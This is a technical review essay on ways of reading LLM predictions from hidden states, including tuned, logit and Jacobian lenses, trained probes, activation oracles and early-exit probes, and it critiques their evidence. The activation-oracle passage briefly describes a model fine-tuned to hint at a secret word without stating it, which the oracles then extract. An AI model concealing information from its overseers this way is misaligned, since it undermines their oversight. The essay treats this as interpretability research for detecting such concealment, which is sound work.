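In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the published tuned lenses to follow predictions through four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top prediction at every layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, such as "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

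At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common accounted for about 10%, a share that roughly quadrupled by the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of the first-layer predictions from the top ten tokens and nearly all of those from outside the top thousand. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their view, early layers predict common words because they lack context, and later layers replace those words.

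The figures could show common words dominating the top predictions even if the model had not computed those words as guesses. If a layer held no information about the text, the tuned lens would minimize KL divergence by outputting the same distribution at every position, the average of the model's final distributions. "The" might get 5% of the probability in that average, more than any other token, and so be the top prediction every time.

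However, the first layer does seem to hold some information. About 20% of the common-token predictions match the final output, and a lens that always predicted "the" would probably match it much less often, because "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text. The state after one layer contains the current token, and if that token is "of", "the" is a good prediction.

### Which tokens take more layers

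Gupta and colleagues also took the token that the model finally output and looked for the first layer at which it was the lens's top prediction. They did this for ordinary text, sorted by part of speech, and for factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For the facts they used only answers that the model got right. The approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B are:

| Token the model outputs | First layer at the top | Relative depth |
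|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 0.16 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 | 0.38 |
| Fact of a single token | 15 | 0.47 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 | about 0.6 |
| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 | 0.63 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 | 0.84 |

The order was similar in Llama 3 8B, where determiners became the top prediction at about layer 5, one-token facts at about layer 20, and the first token of longer facts at about layer 25. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions.

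The lens may predict determiners correctly at early layers partly by luck. If it predicts "the" by default from layer 1 onward, it will be right from the start whenever the model ends up outputting "the", even if no early layer has computed that "the" belongs there. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis using the last time a token moved into the top ranks instead of the first, and found the same pattern. This rules out brief lucky appearances, but not a default that persists through every layer.

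The first token plausibly needs more layers because it depends on where the statue is, whereas "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. The first token of a two-token answer also needed more layers than the second when the answer was wrong, in all four models. Among wrong answers, however, longer facts did not need more layers than one-token facts. This makes Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that a long answer takes more work because the model has to predict the rest of it in advance less convincing, since the same would apply to a long wrong answer.

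To check the two patterns, Gupta and colleagues stopped the model before its last layer and counted how often its top prediction at that point matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But they also decoded these early predictions with the tuned lens, so the check depends on the method it is meant to support.

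### Collecting the options, then choosing

The result closest to predicting an answer comes from questions with a fixed set of options. Gupta and colleagues used four tasks, including MMLU (exam questions with options A to D) and SST (labeling movie reviews as positive or negative). Each prompt began with four solved examples. At every layer, they tracked how high the options ranked in the lens's distribution.

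In Pythia 6.9B, the answer options rose from low in the vocabulary ranking to the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but their order took much longer to settle. On MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" stayed ahead on average up to the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this as two phases, in which the model first collects the valid options and then reasons between them.

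They then tested the boundary between the phases with activation patching, which does not involve the lens. They ran the model on an SST review, saved the hidden state at the position where it was about to answer, and inserted that state at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

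This fits how attention works. After an early replacement, the remaining layers can still use the exam question from earlier positions to write the letters into the state, but after a late one, too few layers remain to undo the sentiment answer. The experiment shows by which layer the set of options is settled at the last position.

Decoding each layer doesn't show when the model chooses between the answer letters. To find that, one would take the state from an MMLU question whose answer is B, insert it at the same layer in a question whose answer is C, and repeat this across layers to find the first at which the output changes to B. The model might also do much of the reasoning at earlier positions, such as the end of each option, and copy the result to the last position. Calling the second phase "reasoning" is therefore an interpretation of changing ranks.

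The lens nevertheless predicted the boundary well in three of the four models. Gupta and colleagues placed the boundary at the first layer where valid options fill the top ranks (the top four for MMLU and the top two for SST), and in those three models this layer matched the one at which the patched model changed its behavior. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the boundary too late. Its top tokens in the middle layers included "neutral", which was not an SST option, and sometimes a lowercase letter instead of a capital. The model had apparently narrowed its answer to the right kind of word before narrowing it to the exact options, so the late prediction was due as much to the strict definition as to the lens.

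### Can the lens do the model's work?

A tuned lens replaces all later layers with a trained matrix of several million numbers. If a prediction appears at an early layer, the model may have computed it by then, or the lens may have computed it from simpler information. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives evidence that the second possibility is a real concern.

Chang and Bergen studied bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. A bigram model predicts "States" after "United" whatever the text is about. They looked for small sets of parameters that produce such predictions when all others are set to zero. They then compared the resulting surprisals, the negative log-probabilities of the actual next tokens, with those of a true bigram model. In Pythia 1B, just 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.96. Most of these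 parameters were in the feed-forward steps, with the largest share in the first layer's. Removing them from the full model severely damaged it, leaving it repeating a single common token.

In an appendix, they trained a linear map from the token embeddings to the unembedding, skipping all the layers. This is essentially a tuned lens applied before layer 1.

| Model | Embeddings without a trained map | Embeddings with a trained map |
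|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 |

In two of the three models, the map alone achieved a correlation of more than 0.9 with bigram surprisal. A tuned lens at an early layer could therefore show "States" after "United" even if no layer had made that prediction. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens is too weak a probe and misses predictions that are there, while the tuned lens may be so strong that it shows predictions the model hasn't made. They add that "intermediate prediction" has no clear definition.

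They fitted the map to the output of their bigram subnetwork, whereas an ordinary tuned lens is fitted to the output of the full model. This probably matters little. If a lens's only input is the current token, its best prediction is the average of the model's final distributions after that token, and for a well-trained model this average should be close to the bigram distribution. Training on the full model's output would thus lead to roughly the same predictions. The low value for Pythia 160M is harder to explain. Vector length can't be the reason, because the small GPT-2 has vectors of the same length. How well a linear map works without the layers evidently varies between models.

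The result also weakens the argument that training a lens on the model's own output doesn't reward learning anything extra. This training doesn't reward learning facts the model doesn't know, but it can reward learning to do in one step what the model does over several layers. The prediction then appears at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it.

Chang and Bergen also measured how far one would have to rotate a layer's states to match those of the last layer. In GPT-2 Large, the typical angle fell from 70.5 degrees for the embeddings to 46.3 degrees after the first layer. So the first layer itself does a good part of the conversion from the current token to the next one, and the bigram-like predictions after it may well come from the model rather than the lens.

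Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens in several ways, mostly to address a different concern, that training by KL divergence favors common tokens. They found that the average probability the lens gives each token matches the final layer's average, even when the lens is applied to early layers. But the uninformed lens described above would pass this check perfectly, because it outputs the same average distribution everywhere. They also argue that a flaw in the training would make common tokens dominate at every layer, since every lens has the same training objective, and they found that common tokens dominate only at early layers. However, a lens that falls back on common tokens when it has little information would produce the same pattern.

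A more informative check was to retrain the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction at the early layers, so the weighting of the loss is unlikely to be the main reason it appears there so often. The check may not settle the matter, because the lens applies one map to the whole vocabulary, and training that raises other common words such as "a" may also raise "the". The logit lens isn't trained, and rare tokens dominate its early-layer predictions instead, but Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to its poor performance at those layers.

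The patching experiment is the paper's strongest evidence because it doesn't use a lens. It supports the claim that models settle on a set of options well before the final layer. It doesn't test whether early layers propose common words, or the layer numbers given for determiners and facts, which all depend on the tuned lens. A lens trained on the embeddings alone would be a useful baseline for those numbers, because any token it predicts correctly can be predicted without any layers.

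### How architecture moves the curve

The layer at which a prediction becomes readable also depends on how the model is built. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) notes that ordinary transformers use up early layers recognizing fixed phrases. In the paper's example, when a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its state for "Wales" represents a region of the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, the title "Princess of Wales" at layer 4, and the person only at layer 6.

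Lngram adds a lookup table to take over this work. It converts the hidden state at each position into a series of short binary codes, uses the codes from two or three consecutive positions as an address, and adds the vector stored at that address to the residual stream. Zheng and colleagues built it into layers 2 and 12 of a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters, and removed some of the model's feed-forward networks to keep its size about the same. They trained the modified and original models on the same 35 billion tokens.

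They then applied the logit lens to both models and measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the model's own final distribution. In the model with the table, the prediction was further from the final distribution at layer 1 but closer at most middle and later layers. Its output could therefore be read at an earlier layer, even though both models had the same training text and number of layers.

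Since this is the logit lens, the lower divergence could mean only that the table's vectors suit the unembedding better. A second measure, which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs, makes this less likely. By that measure, many middle layers resembled layers two or three deeper in the ordinary model. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version with 23 layers, which averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the ordinary model with 24. It did worse on two of the five, and on MMLU all versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. It is therefore less certain that the table saves a whole layer than that it shifts the curves. Still, the shift alone is a reason not to treat the depth at which an answer becomes readable as a property of the question.

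### A lens that is not limited to the next token

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) accompanies a technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces another alternative to the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also puts a matrix in place of the later layers, but derives it from the model's own responses. If one changes the state at layer *l* and position *t* very slightly, the final-layer states at that position and all later ones shift in turn. For small changes this relationship is linear, and its matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. The lens uses the average of these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts:

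*J*(*l*) = E[ ∂*x*(*L*, *t*′) / ∂*x*(*l*, *t*) ], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

JacobianLens(*x*(*l*)) = softmax(*W* Norm(*J*(*l*) *x*(*l*)))

The top tokens are thus words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. *J* isn't fitted to the model's output distribution, so it can't learn a table of bigrams merely because that would lower a training loss. Some of what *J* decodes from a layer still comes from later layers, to the extent that they do the same thing in every context.

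The paper reports what the lens shows at each depth, mainly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the top tokens are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers, meaningful words appear, many of which are neither in the prompt nor about to be in the output. In the last few layers, the predicted next token replaces them. In one example, the prompt asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote the numbers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed.

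With tuned lenses, the next-token prediction instead appears to improve gradually from the first layer to the last. The inclusion of later tokens in *J* does not seem to explain the difference, since the paper reports similar results for a version restricted to the current position. The difference more likely comes from the purpose of each lens. A tuned lens is trained only to match the next-token distribution, so its training does not reward giving "halfway" a high probability if the next token is a number. The gradual convergence may therefore be partly due to the training target. For an answer that comes several sentences later, such as the letter B after the explanation about bone cells, a probe trained on that answer is a more direct test than a lens trained on the next token.

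## Small networks trained to answer a question from the hidden states

A lens still uses the model's own unembedding as its last step. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that step with a small trained network, which answers a multiple-choice question from the hidden states of all layers. The network is trained on the correct answers, so it learns to give a different answer where the model is wrong. The results show how much the hidden states reveal about the right answer beyond what the model puts into its output. They are weaker evidence of how well one could predict the output itself.

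### From all layers to one answer

Each prompt contains a question and its lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so the hidden states at the last token form a table with 80 rows and 8,192 columns. The network first computes 32 weighted sums of the numbers in each row, using the same weights for every layer. It then computes 8 weighted sums down each of the 32 columns, which mixes the layers. Finally, it lines up the remaining 256 numbers, computes a score for each option, and applies the softmax:

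80 × 8,192 → 80 × 32 → 8 × 32 → 256 → 4 or 5 options

The network normalizes the numbers before each step. After the first two steps, it sets negative values to zero, so it isn't a linear probe.

Shrinking the table one side at a time keeps the network small, at about 264,000 weights. An MLP with 32 hidden units on all 655,360 numbers would have 21 million. However, the network has to use the same 32 sums for every layer, even though layers arrange their information differently.

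Chételat and colleagues point out that a network of this shape can reproduce the model's answer. If the first step passes on all 8,192 numbers unchanged, the second gives the last layer a weight of 1 and every other layer a weight of 0, and the third uses the model's own normalization and unembedding, the output is exactly the model's probabilities for the letters. The network they trained keeps only 32 numbers per layer, but that is more than enough to hold the scores of four or five letters, so it could probably come close to reproducing those probabilities.

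Training doesn't always find such a solution. A linear probe on the last hidden state could also match the model's choice on every question, because the unembedding is linear and Llama's normalization doesn't change which letter scores highest. On MMLU, however, the probe got 65.9% of questions right and the model 73.9%, even though the probe was trained on almost 100,000 questions.

### Results on Llama 3 70B

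Chételat and colleagues compared the network with smaller versions that read fewer layers, and with QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources and adjusts a small number of weights added to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model's direct answer | Network on last layer | Network on last ten | Network on all layers | Fine-tuning |
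|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 36.5 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 82.2 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 95.5 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 64.3 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| MMLU (exams) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

The network trained on all layers beats the direct answer significantly on every set except MMLU, where it gains 0.2 points. Even fine-tuning gains only about one point there. On AQuA, the network gets 89% of the improvement from fine-tuning in about a fifth of the computing time. Nearly all of that time is spent running the model once over the training questions to store its hidden states.

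More than half of the gain on AQuA and HellaSwag comes from the last layer alone. The model computes its own answer from the same vector, so this part of the gain comes only from a better way of reading it. Adding the earlier layers gains another 3.7 points on AQuA and 2.1 on HellaSwag, both more than the reported margins of error. On the other four datasets, the earlier layers add at most 1.6 points, which may be noise.

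A net gain of 10.8 points on AQuA means that the network corrected the model on at least 11 of every 100 questions. The hidden states contained information that the model didn't use in its output. Because the network and the model gave different answers to the corrected questions, they can agree on at most 89% of the AQuA questions, which makes the network a poor predictor of what the model will say. This limit falls as the network's gain over the model grows.

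It is less clear how close the model itself came to the right answer. Chételat and colleagues suggest that the network may learn skills the model lacks, and the network was trained on 68,000 solved algebra problems. They also made the AQuA test set by randomly splitting the original training set. If that set contains several versions of the same problem, some will be in both the new training set and the test set. They did not include a text-only baseline, which would show how much of the gain depends on the model's activations.

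### Which layers help, and on which questions

Earlier hidden states help even though the last one is the sum of everything the layers added. Chételat and colleagues give three possible reasons. The last layer may arrange the information in a way that suits next-token prediction but not a new classifier. Some layers may specialize in certain abilities, which would make it useful to read them directly. Later layers may also overwrite what earlier ones added, because the hidden state has only 8,192 dimensions. Each of the 80 layers has 64 attention heads that contribute 128 dimensions each, so keeping all the contributions separate would take 655,360.

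The overwriting argument shows that the heads' contributions must overlap if every head uses its full range. That overlap doesn't necessarily erase the answer, because a choice among five options takes at most 2.3 bits. The first reason fits the theory of usable information better.

When the logit lens was applied to each of the 80 layers separately, its accuracy was marginal until layer 35, a relative depth of 0.44, and then jumped almost to its final level on every set of questions. The logit lens is weak at early layers, so a trained probe might find the answer at an earlier layer.

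They also measured how strongly the network's prediction responds to small changes in each layer's state, by summing the squared derivatives with respect to the state's 8,192 numbers. The earliest layers had the least influence, while the middle and later ones had roughly equal influence. This measure probably understates the influence of the later layers. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, and since the network normalizes them first, a change of fixed size affects a longer vector less.

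The gains were largest on the sets where the model was least confident. Chételat and colleagues measured confidence on each question as the gap between the model's two highest option probabilities. Ranking the six sets from smallest gap to largest gives the same order as ranking them from largest gain to smallest, except that MedMCQA and MMLU, where the gains are close to zero, are swapped. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the model is much more accurate on HellaSwag than on LogiQA and yet gains more on HellaSwag. A small amount of extra information would plausibly change more answers when two options are nearly tied. But this comparison covers only six sets, and their subjects, such as algebra and medicine, differ in many ways besides the model's confidence. Comparing high-confidence and low-confidence answers within one set would be a better test.

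### Two probes on the same states

If one probe learns the correct answer and another learns the model's own choice, the two can be compared layer by layer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained such pairs of linear probes on the state just before the answer. The probes for the model's own choice often exceeded 90% accuracy. For the correct-answer probes on Llama 3.1 8B, they report:

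| Questions | Model's accuracy | Probe's gain in accuracy | Agreement of probe and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, with options) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |

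The lower rows are more surprising. The model gets 15% of the ARC questions wrong, yet a probe trained on the correct answers agrees with the model on 98% of them, so it must repeat most of the model's mistakes. On the MMLU questions, the model is wrong almost half the time, and the probe still agrees with it on 91%. The probe in effect predicts the model's output, presumably because the hidden states contain little else about the answer that a linear probe can read. For questions like these, it may matter less than it seems whether a probe is trained on the correct answers or on the model's answers.

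The top rows are harder to interpret. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't contain enough information. In the two BBQ sets that Park and colleagues used, Llama chooses that option on 13 to 27% of the questions, and the probes choose it on 38 to 51%. Park and colleagues believe the model represents the right answer internally but tends to choose a definite one. However, the probes are trained on thousands of labels, so they can learn that "undetermined" is often right, which is information that the model wasn't given. TruthfulQA has a similar weakness, because its questions invite popular wrong answers and a probe can learn to avoid them.

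On TruthfulQA, the probe for the correct answer improves steadily with depth in Llama, while the probe for the model's own choice lags behind at earlier layers and then improves sharply. Llama may compute the correct answer first and override it later. The same curves would appear if the probe identified the correct option from its wording, which is available at early layers, before the model's own choice is determined.

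In their study of three-digit addition, Sun and colleagues checked whether their probe for the correct sum was itself doing the addition. At layer 5 of 26, probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but no probe could read the correct sum until much deeper layers. A probe able to add should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were readable. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probe refines partial, noisy information about the correct sum than that the model holds a clean copy of it.

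### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold

The studies so far compare a probe with a single answer from the model, which may undersell what the model's output contains. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a fairer comparison. They take many possible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and let a scoring method rank them. With *S* for the score, the method's knowledge of the question is

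*K* = share of all (right, wrong) pairs with *S*(right) > *S*(wrong)

They call a model's knowledge hidden if a score based on its hidden states has a higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, though B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers are right, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B assigns to writing them puts three of the eight pairs in the correct order, and "BMW" has the highest probability by far. Asking the model whether each answer is true ranks five pairs correctly, and a linear probe on the hidden states ranks all eight correctly.

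Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of 1,000 sampled answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues had added the correct answer to the list by hand in those cases, so the probe only had to recognize an answer that the model practically never produces, which takes less ability than coming up with it.

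Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what other studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, 1,200 logical arguments, half of them with a false conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The model answered yes every time, so it scored 50%, but a linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

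They then looked at the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", which requires no probe. Its AUC was 0.89, so the output ranked the arguments well. But every difference was positive, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always said yes. Subtracting a single constant, chosen on other types of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four solved examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the differences back toward zero. The probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than that of the logit difference, but only 0.008 higher in the 8B model.

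Part of the probe's score was also unrelated to logic. A probe trained on prompts containing only the conclusion, with the premises removed, still reached an AUC of 0.82, presumably because false conclusions often sound less plausible.

A misplaced threshold could explain other gaps too. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports that probes classified candidate answers to planning problems with an average accuracy of 0.66, against 0.50 for the models' own judgments. If half of the candidates were valid, a model that always answered yes would also score 0.50, even if its logits separated valid candidates from invalid ones.

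It can't explain all of them. Gekhman and colleagues compare rankings, which don't change if one adds a constant to every score. For Llama 3 70B, Chételat and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on only the model's logits for the answer letters, which can correct any fixed preference for one letter. On CosmosQA it recovered 1.3 of the 1.9 points that the network trained on all layers gained, and on HellaSwag 1.4 of 5.0. On the algebra problems in AQuA, where the gain was largest, it recovered 0.4 of 10.8, so most of that gain came from information that isn't in the letter logits.

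### Middle layers and outside tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states on tasks unrelated to the model's answer. They used each layer's output as a summary of a text for 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, which involve classifying texts, grouping them or ranking them by relevance. On nearly every task, a middle layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. This was true of ordinary transformers such as Pythia, of BERT, and of Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

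Some of this advantage may come from picking the best of many layers, but luck is unlikely to produce a 16% advantage or to put the best layer near the middle so often. Skean and colleagues suspect that the last layer is too specialized for the model's training task. Results from image models support this. Four image models that don't predict an image piece by piece kept improving up to the last layer, while one that does had its best layers in the middle, like a language model.

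These results don't show that middle layers are best for predicting the model's own output. People supplied the labels in these tasks, and a layer can represent what a text is about very well without indicating the next word. The last layer is worse at classifying texts because it is specialized for predicting the next token.

### Language models as decoders

A probe can answer only the question it learned. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations in plain words. An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and several placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add one stored activation *v* to the oracle's own hidden state *h* at an early layer:

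*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the training questions cover the instructions the model had received, simple properties of the text such as its sentiment, and the words just before or after the activation.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They took the model's activations just before it replied and asked the oracle what the secret word was. On three of four such tests, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, although they had been trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

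An oracle is far larger than any probe in this section and can infer far more by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle might draw that conclusion from the clues and wrongly attribute it to the model. It may also give a plausible answer that has no basis in the activations.

The first oracles read one layer at a time. A preliminary report that a single researcher posted on an online forum found that reading several layers at once helps on tasks outside the training set. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on seven such yes-or-no tasks rose from about 65% with one layer to up to 72% with three and up to 76% with six. Accuracy on the training tasks hardly changed. The largest improvements were on simple properties, such as whether a text is in English. A single early layer might reveal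 these just as well, but the report did not test that.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the researcher who first proposed multi-layer oracles, later found a smaller benefit from using several layers. Their best single-layer results came at a relative depth of 0.62. Five neighboring layers did somewhat better, but they note that choosing one good layer brings most of the gain. Oracles trained for a specific task matched linear probes but never clearly exceeded them. One of their oracles also had a misplaced threshold. On a test for flattery, it nearly always answered no and had an accuracy of 0.50, although its logits had an AUC of 0.83.

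In one task in their benchmark, the oracle has to predict which option the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning and answer at once. High scores can be misleading because an oracle may reconstruct the preceding text from the activations and answer from that text. In an early trial, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text alone, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't regard the trial as strong evidence.

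## Predicting the whole response before the first word is written

Researchers can train a probe to predict a property of the full response, such as its final answer, its length, or whether the model will refuse, using only the hidden states of the prompt, before the model writes anything. If the predictions are reliable, it is sometimes unnecessary to generate the response. An early study of this kind tried to predict only the next few tokens.

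### A few tokens ahead

GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, continues the text "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" produces the token "New". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether that state also reveals "York" and "City", which the model produces one and two steps later.

Linear maps trained on the hidden state at layer 14 predicted the token after the next one correctly about 25% of the time. A second method used GPT-J itself to decode the state. It copied the state into the same layer of a run on an unrelated text, such as a polite request for more information, and had the model continue from there. With ready-made texts like this, accuracy was about 20%, no better than a table of which token most often follows which. Replacing the text with ten trained vectors raised accuracy to just over 48%.

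That figure overstates what one hidden state contains. According to the paper's formulas, the new run also receives the tokens that the model originally produced in between, so when predicting "York", it has both the word "New" and the copied state as input. The table of token pairs is a weak baseline for this. A run with the trained vectors and "New" but without the copied state would have been better. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, and 26% where it was less than 30%.

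For the next token, accuracy was highest at the last layer, while for later tokens it peaked at layer 14, halfway through the network. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode the later tokens. But the peak is partly a result of the method. A copied state can affect later positions only through the layers above it. Layer 28 is the last layer, so a state copied in there can't affect "York", whatever it contains. The fall in accuracy after the middle layers is therefore weak evidence about what late states contain, and the rise up to layer 14 is more informative.

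### Skipping the explanation

Ashok and May predict much further ahead, to the answer the model gives after a whole explanation. For each of 27 datasets, they trained a linear probe on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics of news articles, toxic comments and fact-checking. They reduced every multiple-choice question to the right option and one random wrong option, so a probe that guessed would agree with the model about half the time.

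Agreement varied a good deal between datasets, so the system returns the probe's prediction only if the probe's highest probability reaches a threshold. In that case, the model writes nothing. Otherwise, the model writes its explanation and answers as usual. Researchers call this kind of shortcut an early exit.

On the multiple-choice sets, the probes' confidence was high enough to use their answers for 37% of the questions on average. Across all 27 datasets, the computation needed to run the model fell by 65% on average, and by 4.7% on the dataset with the smallest saving. Accuracy against the correct answers fell by at most 1.34 percentage points and rose by 0.46 on average. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated probes for the multiple-choice and sentiment sets without any examples from the dataset they tested on, computation fell by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

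The losses are small partly because the probe changes few answers. If it answers 37% of the questions and disagrees with the model on a tenth of those, it changes 3.7% of the answers, so accuracy can't fall by more than 3.7 points even if every change is for the worse.

The rise in accuracy is more surprising. With two options, either the model or the probe is right whenever they disagree, so accuracy rises only if the model is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. Ashok and May found that the model tends to be wrong more often where the probe disagrees with it, but that alone isn't enough to raise accuracy. If the model were right on 90% of the questions where the two agree and on 60% of those where they don't, the probe would be right in only 40% of the disagreements, and the early exit would still lower accuracy. On the datasets where accuracy rose, the probe must have been right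 in most of the disagreements. A probe trained on thousands of the model's answers may learn the model's general tendency, which could well be more accurate than the answer that follows one particular explanation.

Ashok and May compare the early exit only with a full chain of thought. Asking the model for its answer directly, without an explanation, would save nearly all of the computation on every question. For deciding whether a film review is positive, the direct answer is probably almost as good. The 65% saving would matter most on datasets where the explanation improves accuracy and the probe still predicts the result, but the averages don't separate those datasets from the rest.

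### What the threshold guarantees

Ashok and May present their probes as having a provable limit on their error, which they derive from conformal prediction, a method for attaching guarantees to any classifier. The standard method needs held-out questions for which one already knows the model's eventual answer. Suppose there are 99. For each, one computes

*s* = 1 − (the probability that the probe gave to the model's answer)

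and sorts the 99 values. For a guarantee of 90%, one takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new question, the method then lists every answer whose value is at most 0.7, which means every answer to which the probe gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its own value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The list therefore contains the model's answer with a probability of at least 90%.

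This guarantee applies to lists of answers, and it holds on average over all questions. If the probe gives one answer a 60% probability and the other 40%, the list contains both. That list is certain to include the right answer, but it is useless for an early exit because it doesn't pick one.

Ashok and May's formulas guarantee that the prediction matches the model's answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. Ashok and May set α to 0.9, so read literally, the guarantee is 10%. In the example, the cutoff would be the 10th smallest value, perhaps 0.05, so the probe would answer only when it gives an option a probability of at least 95%. It would be guaranteed to answer correctly on at least 10% of all questions, with no limit on how often its other answers are wrong.

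Their experiments use a different rule in any case. They choose the lowest threshold *q* for which

(held-out questions with top probability ≥ *q* that the probe gets right) / (all held-out questions with top probability ≥ *q*) ≥ 0.9

where "right" means that the probe matches the model. The rule targets what matters for an early exit, agreement on the questions that the probe actually answers. But it comes with no guarantee, because it treats the agreement measured on a sample as if it were the true value, and it chooses the threshold using the same sample.

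Suppose that at a threshold of 0.80 the probe would answer 100 held-out questions and get 88 right, and at 0.85 it would answer 70 and get 63 right. The rule rejects 0.80 and accepts 0.85, where agreement is exactly 90%. With 70 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points, so the true agreement could easily be 85%. The search makes this worse because it stops at the lowest threshold that passes, and some thresholds pass by luck. As written, the rule also sets no minimum number of questions. If every lower threshold fails, it accepts a threshold that only the single most confident question reaches, as long as the probe gets that question right.

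A rule with a guarantee would require the lower confidence limit on agreement, not just the measured value, to be above 90%, with a correction for the number of thresholds tried. For one threshold fixed in advance, 95% confidence would take at least 29 held-out questions, with all 29 right if there were no more than that. With thousands of held-out questions, the two rules would differ little, so Ashok and May's probes may often come close to their target in practice, though in one test agreement was as low as 84%. Ashok and May still claim provable bounds in the abstract of their revised version, but neither the standard theorem nor their rule limits the error among the questions that the probe answers. The probes they calibrated on other datasets are even further from a guarantee, because the standard theorem assumes that the held-out questions resemble the new ones.

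### Refusals, formats and long outputs

The same method can also predict whether a model will decline to respond. Ashok and May instructed the model to reason about a question and then decline if it had no answer, as with questions about things nobody knows. The probes were confident enough to make a prediction in 15% of cases on one set of such questions and 44% on another. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, where the model was supposed to refuse the malicious ones, they made a prediction in 83% of cases. These predictions matched the model's behavior more than 90% of the time on all three sets.

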